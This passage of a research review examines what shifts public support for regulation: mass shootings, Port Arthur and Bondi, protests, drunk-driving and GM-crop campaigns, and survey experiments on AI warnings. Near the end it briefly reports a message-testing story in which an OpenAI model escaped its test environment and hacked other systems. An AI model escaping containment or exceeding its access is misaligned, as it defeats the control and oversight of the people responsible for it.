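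Newman and Hartman conceded in a reply, *Accounting for Pre-Treatment Exposure in Panel Data* (2019), that neither definition was right. Of the 2,592 people, 64% had lived within 100 miles of another mass shooting in the previous five years. If the first shooting changes people's minds and later ones add little, including these people would hide the effect. Without them, a nearby shooting raised the odds of wanting stricter laws by 27% or 41%, depending on the statistical model. A 27% rise in the odds would increase a person's chance of wanting stricter laws from 40% to about 46%.

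The reply only partly supports the original finding. The 27% estimate was significant only by a lenient standard. When Newman and Hartman excluded everyone exposed in the previous ten years instead of five, the estimate in the same model fell to 5% and was no longer significant. If earlier shootings had been hiding the effect, the stricter exclusion should have made it clearer. Living near a mass shooting probably raises support for gun control a little on average, but a result that depends so much on one coding decision can't settle whether Republicans and Democrats react differently.

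Neither team measured how a shooting affects the whole country, since everyone in the panel could follow the news. Rogowski and Tucker (2018), in *Critical Events and Attitude Change*, came closer by using a national panel survey that was under way when the Sandy Hook shooting happened. They compared people who answered before the shooting with people who answered after it, and compared the same people's answers in December and January. They found no rise in support for gun control and no sign that Americans had polarised. They argue that party leaders had already taken opposite sides on guns, so people interpreted the shooting to suit the views they held, much as Zaller's theory would predict.

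This is hard to reconcile with the jump in national polls after Sandy Hook, but the difference may be due to the questions asked. Rogowski and Tucker measured attitudes to limiting gun ownership on a five-point scale, whereas pollsters often ask whether gun laws should be stricter than they are now. Someone could come to favour one more restriction without changing their general view of guns.

Legislators respond to shootings even when the public does not. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2020), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, found that state legislators introduced 15% more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting in their state. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of new laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled. Where Democrats were in control, shootings had no significant effect on the laws passed. Many Republicans believe that armed citizens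 deter attackers, so they see a shooting as a reason to loosen restrictions. An attack can therefore open Kingdon's policy window for opponents of regulation as well as supporters.

### Port Arthur and Bondi Beach

On 28 April 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at and around Port Arthur, a historic site in Tasmania, Australia. Twelve days later, the federal, state and territory governments agreed to register all guns and ban semi-automatic rifles. Polls show that Australians had already wanted these laws for years, although the attack is often cited as a tragedy that changed public opinion.

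Chapman's *The campaign for gun control* lists polls from before and after the Port Arthur massacre. Chapman campaigned for the new laws, but the figures come from commercial pollsters. In August 1991, 90% of people in Sydney and 89% in Melbourne wanted to ban semi-automatic weapons. In May 1996, the week after Port Arthur, a national poll of 2,058 people found 90% in favour of a ban on automatic and semi-automatic guns. The 1991 figures may be a little high, because a gunman committed a massacre in a Sydney shopping mall at about that time. But a survey of 2,251 people in New South Wales, published the month before Port Arthur, also found that 90% were in favour of registering guns, as were 69% of those with a gun on their property. The state's health minister dismissed the survey as "no better than an opinion poll".

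Chapman reports that support for registration was 95% after the massacre. *After Port Arthur* (Norberry, Woolner and Magarey, 1996), a parliamentary paper that seems to describe the same poll, gives 88%. Neither figure represents a large rise. Support was somewhat lower for the laws the government proposed. In June, 80% of Australians agreed with "John Howard's new gun control laws", which the pollster named after the prime minister, and 18% disagreed.

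The massacre changed what politicians were prepared to do. After two mass shootings in Melbourne in 1987, a national summit had failed to agree even on banning military-style weapons, mainly because of Tasmania and Queensland. Barrie Unsworth, the premier of New South Wales, walked out and predicted, "It will take a massacre in Tasmania before we get gun law reform". He tightened his own state's laws and lost the 1988 election badly. His party blamed the gun lobby for the defeat and avoided the subject afterwards, although one analyst thought the issue could explain at most 5 of the 20 seats it lost. In the June 1996 poll, only 4% of voters said they would oppose a candidate on a gun group's advice.

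The Port Arthur massacre happened in Tasmania, as Unsworth had feared, and had far more victims than the earlier attacks. It came two months after Howard was elected, when he had little to fear from voters. According to The Independent's *Australia brings in tough new gun laws*, public shock left the reluctant states no choice. The states also had a scheme to adopt, because campaigners had promoted these measures for years and New South Wales had briefly had a similar law in the 1980s.

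Nearly thirty years later, on 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Australian polls from before and after that attack used different questions:

| Date of poll | Pollster or sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | The Australia Institute | 64% wanted stronger gun laws |
| 15–22 December 2025 | YouGov | 44% wanted a ban on the types of weapon used, 48% tighter licensing, 8% no change |
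| After the attack | Resolve | 76% wanted more restrictive laws |
| January 2026 | Essential | 63% supported stronger laws, 18% opposed them |

YouGov's *Australians overwhelmingly support stronger gun laws following Bondi attack* (2025) reports 92% support by adding the first two answers together, but the poll offered two answers for stronger laws and none for looser laws. The Resolve poll, described in City Hub's *Australians Overwhelmingly In Support Of Gun Law Reform*, is easier to compare with The Australia Institute's *Polling* (2025). Each covered 1,010 people, and the 12-point difference is well beyond sampling error. By January, support appeared to be back to its level before the attack. This may be because the government had published details of its bill, because the main opposition parties had come out against it, or because the three pollsters asked different questions. The January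 result still showed majority support, as Predavec, a researcher at The Australia Institute, points out.

Reuters' *Australia's gun control consensus frays after Bondi Beach attack* (2025) contrasts the united leaders of 1996 with the resistance the government met from right-wing populists and some conservatives in 2025. Even so, eight days after the attack, the lower house of the New South Wales parliament passed a bill to limit gun ownership, according to DW (2025).

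### Why some disasters lead to laws

*After Disaster*, by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, compares the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled more than 10 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for 14 years, but in 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which phased in double hulls for tankers. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island led to much less, because the harm was invisible and politicians and activists had already taken sides on nuclear power.

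Birkland's work suggests that four things help turn an event into a law: a visible victim, a plausible culprit, an organised group that wants change, and a ready proposal. The *Exxon Valdez* spill had all four. Television showed birds covered in oil, the ship belonged to a rich company, environmental groups were well organised, and bills had been pending for years. An earthquake has victims but usually no culprit, unless a builder ignored the rules. AI Impacts lists the possible leak of the Covid-19 virus from a laboratory in Wuhan as an event that produced no significant policy change. The pandemic had millions of victims, but nobody has established who or what was to blame.

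These conditions do not guarantee a law. Sandy Hook met all four as clearly as Port Arthur did, yet Congress rejected the main gun-control proposals a few months later. American gun owners had the backing of a powerful organisation and one of the two major parties, while Howard, a conservative, had the support of the opposition. A forecaster should therefore consider organised opposition to a rule as well as organised support. The conditions are also easier to recognise afterwards, because almost any disaster has a possible culprit, and people may agree on whom to blame only because a campaign succeeded.

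### How large the effect is, and how long it lasts

After a disaster that dominates the national news, support for stricter regulation might rise by 0 to about 12 points in the first few weeks. Three Mile Island is near the top of that range, and so is Bondi Beach if the comparison between pollsters is fair. Sandy Hook is at the bottom in the panel study, and support before Port Arthur was already about 90%, so it had little room to rise. A reasonable guess for a new case is a rise of 5 points, half of which disappears within a year. These are rough estimates from a handful of events, most of them American, and the nuclear polls measured opposition to building plants instead of support for rules.

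Larger and longer-lasting shifts in opinion do seem to happen. AI Impacts reports that opposition to genetically modified food rose by at least 10 points in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, after the outbreak of mad cow disease. The disease was unrelated to genetic modification, but it may have destroyed people's trust in those who told them their food was safe. The cloning of Dolly the sheep and campaigns against supermarkets happened in the same years, so it is unclear how much of the change the disease caused.

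A temporary rise in support can last long enough for governments to act. The Australian governments took 12 days in 1996, and the lower house in New South Wales took eight in 2025. When no proposal is ready, or opponents can delay one for a year, most of the extra support may be gone before anyone votes.

All of these estimates are probably too high for an ordinary accident, because researchers and pollsters choose events that people remember. Ten of the 12 entries on the AI Impacts list contributed to some change in policy or institutions, but an accident that changed nothing would be unlikely to make the list. Three Mile Island prompted more than forty polls in about nine months, but a chemical leak that made the local news for two days would prompt none.

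The database of shootings that Newman and Hartman used is a partial exception, because it includes many attacks that few people outside the area would remember. For the smallest attacks, the effect on nearby residents was indistinguishable from zero. A fairer test would list accidents and attacks by the harm they did rather than by their fame, then check whether opinion and legislation changed after each one. In Australia, the list would include the two Melbourne massacres of 1987 and the Sydney massacre of 1991, none of which produced a national gun law.

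## What campaigns for and against a rule do to public support

A campaign can persuade people that a rule is a good idea, or make those who already agree care more about it. It can also change how legislators vote without changing public opinion. These effects are hard to measure because large protests tend to happen where many people already agree with them. Some of the best studies of protest avoid this problem by using differences in the weather, which affect how many people turn out but not how many already agree.

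### Rain on the day of the rally

On 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies of the Tea Party, a new conservative movement against taxes and government spending. *Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared counties where it rained that day with counties that stayed dry. Rain roughly halved attendance, and it was effectively random once the researchers adjusted for how often each county usually gets rain in April. The wet and dry counties had voted much the same way in 2008, so later differences between them probably came from the rallies.

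| Outcome | Difference where it stayed dry |
|---|---|
| Local newspaper coverage that week | About one more article per paper, or 20–25% |
| Strong support for the Tea Party, October 2010 | 6 points higher |
| Opposition to higher taxes on incomes above $250,000, October 2010 | 6 points higher |
| Republican share of the 2010 vote for the House of Representatives | 1.6 points higher |
| Local representative's record in 2010 | About one more conservative vote out of 24 |

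Rain also gives an estimate of how many votes each protester added. It reduced the share of a county's population at the rally by 0.082 percentage points and the share who voted Republican the next year by 1.04 points, which is about 12 or 13 lost votes for each missing protester. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 4 to 21 votes. Even 4 is more than the protesters' own votes could account for, but the rallies also produced local groups that raised money and held more events. The next year's rallies were about twice as large where it had stayed dry in 2009.

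The number of Democratic votes hardly changed, so the rallies probably brought out sympathisers more than they converted opponents. The survey suggests some change of opinion, but it had only about 1,100 respondents, and the result on taxes is borderline statistically significant.

The division is valid only if rain affected votes solely by keeping protesters at home. Mellon reviewed 289 studies in *Rain, rain, go away* and argues that this assumption is doubtful whenever researchers use weather this way, because weather affects many other things. Madestam and colleagues repeated their analysis with rain on other dates and found no combined effect as large, which makes coincidence unlikely. But rain could also have kept reporters away, which would make the figure per protester too high.

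The Tea Party wanted government to do less, so this study is as relevant to campaigns against regulation as to campaigns for it.

### Tactics and news coverage in the 1960s

In December 1962, about 5% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By mid-1963, after police in Birmingham, Alabama, had attacked peaceful Black protesters in front of television cameras, 48% did. The figure then fell almost as quickly. Wasow (2020) argues in *Agenda Seeding* that protesters caused much of this rise by staging events that the press would cover. Civil rights leaders chose Birmingham and Selma partly because they expected the local police to react violently.

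Wasow compared the dates of Black-led protests with 275,000 front-page headlines from seven newspapers, along with opinion polls and speeches in Congress. Headlines about civil rights became more common when nonviolent protest increased, and headlines about riots became more common when violent protest increased. Coverage of civil rights also rose when Congress was debating a bill, so protests were not the only cause of that coverage. Americans became more worried about crime and disorder from the mid-1960s, and 41% named it as the main problem in August 1967.

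He estimated the effect on votes by comparing counties within 100 miles of a protest with similar counties farther away. Nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 1.6 to 2.5 points. This is much smaller than the 43-point jump in the share of people naming civil rights as the top problem, though the two figures measure different things. The vote estimate is the weaker part of the study, because protesters may have chosen places where opinion was already moving their way.

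Differences in rainfall can be used to estimate how violent protests affected voting. In the week after the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, riots broke out in more than a hundred places, but less often where it was raining. In counties that were at least 90% white, a nearby riot lowered the Democratic vote share that November by between 5.6 and 7.9 points. Rain earlier or later in April, when there were few riots, had no detectable effect. Estimates that did not use rain were under 2 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but all the estimates point to a backlash. The political scientist Ryan Enos, quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review, warns against applying this to the present, because racial politics have changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones.

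Legislators do not always react to protests as voters do. Duckman, Manekin and colleagues (2025) found in *Race, Violence, and the Effectiveness of Protest* that the public disapproved of violent protests, but these still drew a policy response. Among nonviolent protests, only those by Black protesters drew a policy response, even though the public approved of them less than of protests by white people.

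### Most protests are soon forgotten

Researchers tend to study famous movements, so their findings probably exaggerate what an ordinary protest achieves. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons (2024) tried to avoid this by covering 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including guns, climate and immigration. They tracked tweets, Google searches and large surveys before and after each wave began, and compared counties with more and less protest.

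A study of U.S. protest movements found that online interest in their subjects rose sharply but returned to normal within two weeks. Nearly every movement had close to zero effect on people's policy views, including the 2018 March for Our Lives, which demanded stricter gun laws and held almost 5,500 protests in its first two weeks. The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, which coincided with more liberal views on race, though this result depends partly on the statistical method. *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, a revised version of the study, reports that the other movements also had minimal effects on legislation, and that protests seldom provoked a backlash unless they turned violent.

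As in the studies of mass shootings, comparing places misses the effect of national news, and comparing dates can't separate the effect of the protests from the effect of the events that prompted them. Still, if large protests usually shifted opinion by several points, this study should have found such a shift more than once.

Protest may have effects that appear only later. In *Every Day Is Earth Day*, Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) found that people in places with unusually bad weather on the first Earth Day, in April 1970, were less supportive of environmental protection 10 to 20 years later. The difference was clearest among those who were of school age at the time. Earth Day may therefore have won future supporters for pollution laws, regardless of its effect on opinion in 1970.

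Dickens (2025), in *Do Protests Work*, reviewed five natural experiments, including the Tea Party and Earth Day studies, and put a 90% probability on protests working in some contexts. He had donated to PauseAI US, which organises protests about AI, and says he wanted to find that protests work. But he threw out a favourable study of Black Lives Matter because rain in the weeks before the protests seemed to affect votes almost as much as rain during them. His pooled estimate covers only two movements, the Tea Party and the 2017 Women's March, and both studies measured votes for candidates rather than support for a policy.

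The evidence on climate protest is more encouraging for campaigners. *The Impacts of Climate Activism*, a review of 50 studies, finds strong evidence that activism shifts public opinion and more moderate evidence that it affects policymakers and voters. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from showing British adults real news articles about disruptive protests. Such studies find larger effects than surveys of the whole public do, possibly because many participants would never otherwise have read the articles.

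A protest will probably draw attention for a week or two and change few minds. It is more likely to matter if the people who meet there go on to build an organisation. Brookings' *Protest changes policy when communities stay organized* (2026) similarly argues for combining protest with steady lobbying.

### Drunk driving, 1980 to 1984

Mothers Against Drunk Driving relied much more on organisation than on mass rallies. Candy Lightner founded it in California in 1980, after a driver with previous drunk-driving arrests killed her 13-year-old daughter. Within four years it had chapters in most states. Bereaved parents spoke to reporters, sat in on trials and testified to legislators, and states passed hundreds of new drunk-driving laws in the first half of the 1980s.

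The group also wanted a national drinking age of 21. Many states had lowered their drinking ages in the early 1970s, so teenagers could drive across a state border to drink. In June 1984 the Senate voted 81–16 to withhold some highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. President Reagan had opposed the idea as federal interference, but he changed his mind that month and signed the law on 17 July. Every state had complied by 1988.

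Most Americans seem to have supported a national drinking age of 21 before the campaign peaked. Gallup found between 75% and 80% in favour in January 1983, and again in June 1984. Both polls were taken after the campaign began in 1980, so it may have raised support in its first two years. But Michigan voters had already raised their state's drinking age to 21 in 1978. The campaign probably helped mainly by making the subject more prominent and making opposition to the bill look heartless.

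The main opponents of a drinking age of 21 were alcohol sellers, students and conservatives who defended states' rights. None of them could easily argue against a bereaved mother, and the people who would lose most were aged 18 to 20, seldom voted, and would soon be 21. This may also explain why the law lasted. Congress had also threatened to withhold highway money from states without motorcycle helmet laws, but motorcyclists ride for decades and had time to organise a repeal.

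### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a nuclear freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The campaign for it became one of the largest American protest movements of the century. On 12 June 1982, up to a million people marched in New York, and by the end of that year voters in nine states had approved a freeze in referendums. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed one by 278 to 149 the following May. The Senate never agreed, and no freeze took place.

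In most polls from 1982 to 1984, more than 70% of Americans favoured a mutual, verifiable nuclear freeze. Support was already about that high when national pollsters began asking regularly in 1982, and two more years of campaigning did not raise it much. But in a May 1982 CBS News/New York Times poll, most people said they would oppose a freeze if it left the Soviet Union stronger or if either side could cheat undetected.

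Reagan's administration focused on those doubts. It said a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage, and Reagan suggested that Soviet agents were manipulating the protesters. As an alternative, he offered negotiations to reduce the number of weapons, which allowed people who feared nuclear war to support him. In 1984 he won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who backed the freeze. Many voters must have favoured the freeze and chosen Reagan anyway, so their support for it did him little harm.

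The movement may still have influenced Reagan. As early as April 1982, he told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you", and in 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained a hot issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. The two countries signed treaties cutting their arsenals in 1987 and 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 was probably a much larger cause of both treaties, but public pressure gave Reagan a reason to start talking before then.

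### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Shipments of American genetically modified soya began reaching Europe in late 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. Greenpeace and other groups tried to block the shipments, activists tore up test fields, and campaigners pressed supermarkets to stop selling modified foods. By 1999 most large British chains had promised to remove modified ingredients from their own-brand products. The European Union approved no new modified crops after October 1998, and in June 1999 several governments said they would block further approvals until there were stricter rules. This unofficial moratorium lasted until 2004.

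Opinion changed a lot during this campaign, unlike in the cases of the drinking age and the freeze. Opposition rose by at least 10 points in many countries, though not only because of the campaign, since mad cow disease and Dolly the sheep also worried people in those years. But campaigners connected these worries to a particular product. They also talked less about the probability of harm than about a foreign company forcing an unwanted technology on consumers and farmers.

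Conditions were also unusually favourable. The first modified crops helped farmers control weeds and insects but gave shoppers no benefit they would notice, so shoppers felt they would lose nothing by giving them up. Green parties were in the governing coalitions of France and Germany, and a few governments could block approvals for the whole European Union. In the United States, where the same companies sold the same crops, regulators continued to approve them.

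### How much did protest matter?

In 2023, one researcher tried to estimate how much protests had contributed to past limits on technology, to judge whether protests against AI could work. Each estimate is the probability of the outcome with protests minus its probability without them.

| Outcome | Estimated contribution of protest |
|---|---|
| European moratorium on modified crops | 30–50 points |
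| Reagan's turn towards arms control | 20–40 points |
| The arms treaties that followed | 5–15 points |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out after 2011 | 10–30 points |
| National bans on ozone-damaging CFC gases in the late 1970s | 5–25 points |

These figures are one researcher's personal judgements, not the output of a statistical model. The researcher, who had joined several AI protests, read about most of the cases for two to four hours each and then guessed a range. The crop moratorium received a longer, separate study. The original definition of protests' contribution was wrong because it subtracted the probability without protests from 100%, as if protests had made the outcome certain. If the moratorium had a 50% chance without protests and a 90% chance with them, protests contributed 40 percentage points, but the original definition would give 50. The researcher corrected the definition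 after a reader pointed out the error.

The choice of cases is a more serious problem. All of them ended in some kind of restraint, so they can't show how often protest fails. They also lack a comparison as good as the one between wet and dry counties. The ranges are useful mainly for ranking the cases, and I think the 30–50% estimate could be off by more than 20 points.

Another reader objected that lessons from crops and nuclear power may mislead AI campaigners, because AI companies could afford to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying and governments consider AI vital to national competitiveness, which they never thought of modified maize. He thought campaigners should direct politicians to a scientific consensus, as with CFCs, because politicians who hear only public anger may pass bad rules. The researcher replied that a company's wealth is different from what it spends on lobbying,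 and that German energy firms lost with about €73 billion at stake. This is a fair answer to the claim that rich industries always win, but it is less convincing on competitiveness. The objection is also stronger now because AI companies have grown enormously since 2023.

### How opponents campaign

The effect of industry campaigns on opinion is hard to measure. Companies advertise most when they are in trouble, so their advertising often coincides with falling support even if it helps them. In the summer of 1998 Monsanto, the leading maker of modified crops, spent about $5 million on a European advertising campaign. Its private polling, which leaked that November, showed British support for the crops still collapsing. The advertisements may have reminded people of a company they distrusted, or they may have slowed the decline.

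Casting doubt on the evidence is easier than defending a product, because opponents of a rule need only persuade people that it is too early to act. In January 1954, American cigarette companies published a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, saying there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research. A tobacco executive described the strategy in a 1969 memo as "Doubt is our product". In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who believed that smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968, four years after the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, officially confirmed the link. The companies failed to stop people from accepting the evidence. They may have delayed acceptance by several years, but the delay is hard to measure because there is no comparable country without a tobacco industry.

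Appeals to freedom work best against rules that ordinary people have to obey. They helped defeat seat-belt bills in the 1970s, but would sound odd from a chemical company opposing limits on its pollution. Companies therefore tend to talk about cost, jobs and consumer choice, or encourage customers to complain on their behalf. In 1993, for instance, Philip Morris helped set up the National Smokers Alliance, which presented smoking bans as an attack on smokers' rights.

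Opponents can also propose a milder alternative. Reagan offered arms talks instead of a nuclear freeze, and alcohol companies have long paid for campaigns urging people to drink responsibly. Polls may then show that people are as worried about the problem as before but less supportive of the original rule. Attacking the campaigners is riskier, and it backfired on General Motors when the company had Ralph Nader followed.

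Some companies change sides when a rule starts to look profitable. The chemical company DuPont resisted limits on CFCs, but by the mid-1980s it expected to earn more from substitutes if governments restricted CFCs everywhere. It supported the international agreement of 1987. When the main opponent drops its opposition, a law can pass without any change in public opinion.

### When an agreed issue becomes a party issue

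If most people in both parties favour a rule, its opponents gain a great deal by getting people to associate it with one party. In Zaller's theory, attentive supporters of the other party will then begin to reject it. Opponents need a prominent politician on their side to create this association.

The drinking age stayed out of party politics largely because Reagan dropped his objection. A Democratic senator, Frank Lautenberg, sponsored the measure, and Reagan's transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, backed it. If Reagan had campaigned against it as federal bullying, some Republican voters would probably have followed him. The nuclear freeze also had sponsors from both parties at first, Democrat Edward Kennedy and Republican Mark Hatfield. But it directly challenged Reagan's defence policy, so he was almost bound to oppose it, and the Democrats adopted it for the 1984 election.

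Even then, overall public support stayed above 70%, so a rule can become a party issue in Congress without losing majority support in the polls.

A rule is most at risk of becoming partisan when it resembles an issue the parties already fight about, such as federal power or business regulation, and when all of its best-known advocates come from one side. The European campaign against genetically modified crops brought together environmentalists, consumer groups, small farmers and religious organisations. The farmers' involvement would have made it harder for opponents to dismiss the campaign as a left-wing cause.

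## Survey experiments on what changes people's minds

After a disaster or during a campaign, news coverage, party statements and private conversations all change at once, so it is hard to tell which changed people's opinions. In a survey experiment, researchers control what changes. They randomly divide respondents into groups, give each group a different text or question, and compare the answers.

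### What random assignment can show

Suppose a pollster asks 2,000 adults about the speed device and tells a random half of them that it adds $300 to the price of a car. Support is 58% in that half and 70% in the other, so mentioning the price lowered support by about 12 points. Because the split was random, the two halves should be alike in party, income and driving habits, and also in ways the pollster didn't ask about. The margin of error for the difference is about 4 points.

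Survey experiments provide strong evidence of cause, but people usually answer within minutes and without hearing the other side. They read the message only because they are taking a survey, when most would otherwise scroll past it, and some may guess what answer the researcher wants. These conditions tend to make effects larger than they would be in ordinary life.

The effects may also fade quickly. In early 2006, political scientists randomised the timing of television advertisements for the governor of Texas, with his campaign's cooperation. The advertisements raised his support considerably in the week they ran, but most of the gain had disappeared a week later.

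Some influences are probably stronger outside a survey. A party leader can repeat a message for months, while an experiment usually delivers it once. And if respondents already know about a danger, reminding half of them will change little, even if the original news changed many minds.

### Evidence about the danger and the remedy

In 1978, when most Americans still opposed seat-belt laws, the psychologist Paul Slovic and two colleagues tested whether it mattered how people heard the crash statistics. They told some people that the chance of dying on any one car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million. They told others that the chance over a lifetime of driving, about 40,000 trips, was roughly 1 in 100. These are the same risk, since

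1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000 ≈ 0.011.

People who heard the lifetime figure were more favourable to wearing belts and to making protection compulsory. The experiment was small and measured attitudes straight away, so it can't show that better statistics would have won over the public in the 1970s. But it suggests one reason a decade of safety publicity achieved so little: drivers decide whether to buckle up one trip at a time, and the danger on any one trip is tiny.

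Researchers have since run many experiments with a different kind of information, evidence about whether a policy works. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies* (Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 36 studies, most of them American and most about health. Evidence that a policy works raised support by 0.11 standard deviations, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 54% if opinions follow a bell curve. Evidence that a policy fails, or has drawbacks such as high costs, lowered support by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 44%.

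The gain of 4 points is the more reliable figure. It comes from 35 estimates covering almost 31,000 people, and it stayed about the same when the researchers dropped the studies with weak methods. The loss of 6 points comes from ten estimates. Only three were left after the studies with weak methods were dropped, and those three showed a smaller loss that could have been due to chance.

These experiments gave people only one side of the argument. In a real debate over a law, supporters would present evidence that it works, and opponents would say it was useless or too expensive. If the two average effects added together, support would fall from 50% to 49%. Reynolds and colleagues say existing studies cannot show what happens when messages compete in the real world.

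Some studies report their results in a way that makes the effects look larger. In a survey published in 2014, between 20% and 31% of respondents became more supportive of each of four traffic-safety laws after reading evidence about it. Those percentages don't subtract people who became less supportive, so the net gain was probably smaller.

### Warnings about AI

Some critics of AI companies argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people from an online panel, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. In three experiments between February and June 2024, participants read five news headlines, with short summaries, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or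 its benefits. A control group read none.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read the headlines also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. The best evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where reading them lowered ratings of how much those harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This effect fell just short of statistical significance after an adjustment for the number of tests, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

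This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't reduce a person's other worries, at least for a few minutes. Hoes and Gilardi describe no later follow-up. Participants could also rate themselves as more worried about everything at once, whereas a legislature has to choose which bills to debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the finding leaves open whether existential-risk stories affect funding and regulators' attention.

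People's worry about a risk and their support for regulating it can also respond differently to the same message. In another experiment, 1,200 Americans read about existential risk from AI in a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone, or read nothing about it. The fearful version raised perceived risk the most, but the hopeful version increased support for regulation more, partly because it made people think regulation could work. This fits the research on policy effectiveness. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development, so the most effective message may depend on the rule.

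*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings of extinction are a poor way to mobilise the public. It finds little evidence that years of prominent warnings have increased public interest in regulating AI. The experiments show that such warnings can change survey ratings, which is consistent with the paper's argument because mobilisation requires people to care enough to act.

The consulting firm Engagious has tested messages that include a real AI incident. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one story appealed to both conservative and liberal men and women in focus groups that July and August. The story began with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are too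 small to measure public opinion. Also, everyone who liked the story had heard all of it, so it is unknown how much the incident added to its appeal.

Researchers could isolate the effect of an incident by showing all respondents the same message and adding the incident for a random half. They could also use a hypothetical accident, such as an AI system shutting down a hospital network. But a paragraph about an imaginary accident would be a poor substitute for weeks of news coverage, and it would leave out what party leaders say afterwards.

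### Costs and party endorsements

Pollsters often test a rule's popularity by mentioning its main drawback, which for AI rules in the United States is usually the risk of falling behind China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most of the 1,741 registered voters it surveyed in February 2026 preferred safety rules even if the country fell behind. In June, the AI Policy Institute gave 1,007 likely voters a series of choices between mandatory safety standards and other policies, and more of them chose the standards each time (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

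Such polls show that a majority can still support regulation after hearing an objection. To measure how much the objection reduces support, the pollster would have to leave it out for a random half of the sample. Losing ground to China is also a distant harm to the country as a whole, and people may react differently to a charge on their own phone bill.

An endorsement from a trusted politician can make people say they would accept a personal cost. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* summarises an experiment by the news outlet Politico and the pollster Public First. The median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill that Trump endorsed. On some measures, his endorsement had more than twice the effect of endorsements from other Republican politicians. Trump's opponents would give up about $33 a month in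 savings to resist him. Nobody had to pay anything, so the true amounts are probably lower.

Most experiments on party cues are weakened because the researchers have to invent an endorsement or choose policies that the parties really disagree about. One team avoided this problem by using a position that the Environmental Protection Agency had taken under both Trump and Biden, when it defended the spraying of citrus crops with antibiotics. The researchers could truthfully attribute this position to either administration while keeping the scientific arguments the same. Among 5,566 participants, support for spraying was 26% lower when the decision came from the other party's administration. If that is a proportional drop, support of 50% would fall to 37%.

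People also gave 15% more to a group that opposed the spraying, so the effect extended to their behavior as well as their stated opinions. But in a later survey that disguised its purpose, they were willing to pay as much for citrus products as before. Apparently they trusted the regulator less but had not become afraid of the fruit.

Party cues can lose influence when people suspect the party's motives. *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* (Robison) reports three experiments in which people followed their party significantly less when they also learned that lobbyists and campaign donors were behind its position. Supporters of a rule that an industry opposes could therefore benefit from publicising the industry's donations.

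Surveys that compare public figures' own statements are harder to interpret. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* found that voters agreed more with statements on AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the technology investor Marc Andreessen. Both the speaker and the wording differed between statements, so either could explain the result. A cleaner test would attribute the same statement to different people.

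When American legislators first took up AI, both parties broadly supported regulating it, partly because neither had an established position, so voters had no party line to follow. Endorsements probably influence people most at this stage, before they have heard much else about a proposal.

### The design of the rule

Support for a rule can depend more on what the rule does than on how its supporters describe it. *Public support for policies to improve population and planetary health* reports an experiment in which more than 5,000 people each judged a policy. The researchers varied the evidence that the policy worked, the type of policy and the behaviour it was meant to change. The behaviour explained about 4% of the variation in support, and the evidence about 1%. All the factors combined left 93% of the variation unexplained.

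A conjoint experiment varies several features of a proposal at once. Respondents see two proposals side by side and choose one. They might see this pair:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who writes the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where they apply | National level | International level |

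Someone who chooses Proposal 1 might care about safety, trust the government or dislike international rules. A single choice can't show which. But the computer fills in the features at random for each new pair, so over thousands of pairs, safety proposals come with government authorities as often as with technology firms, and with national rules as often as with international ones. The effect of safety is then

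share of safety proposals chosen − share of innovation proposals chosen,

and the other features cancel out.

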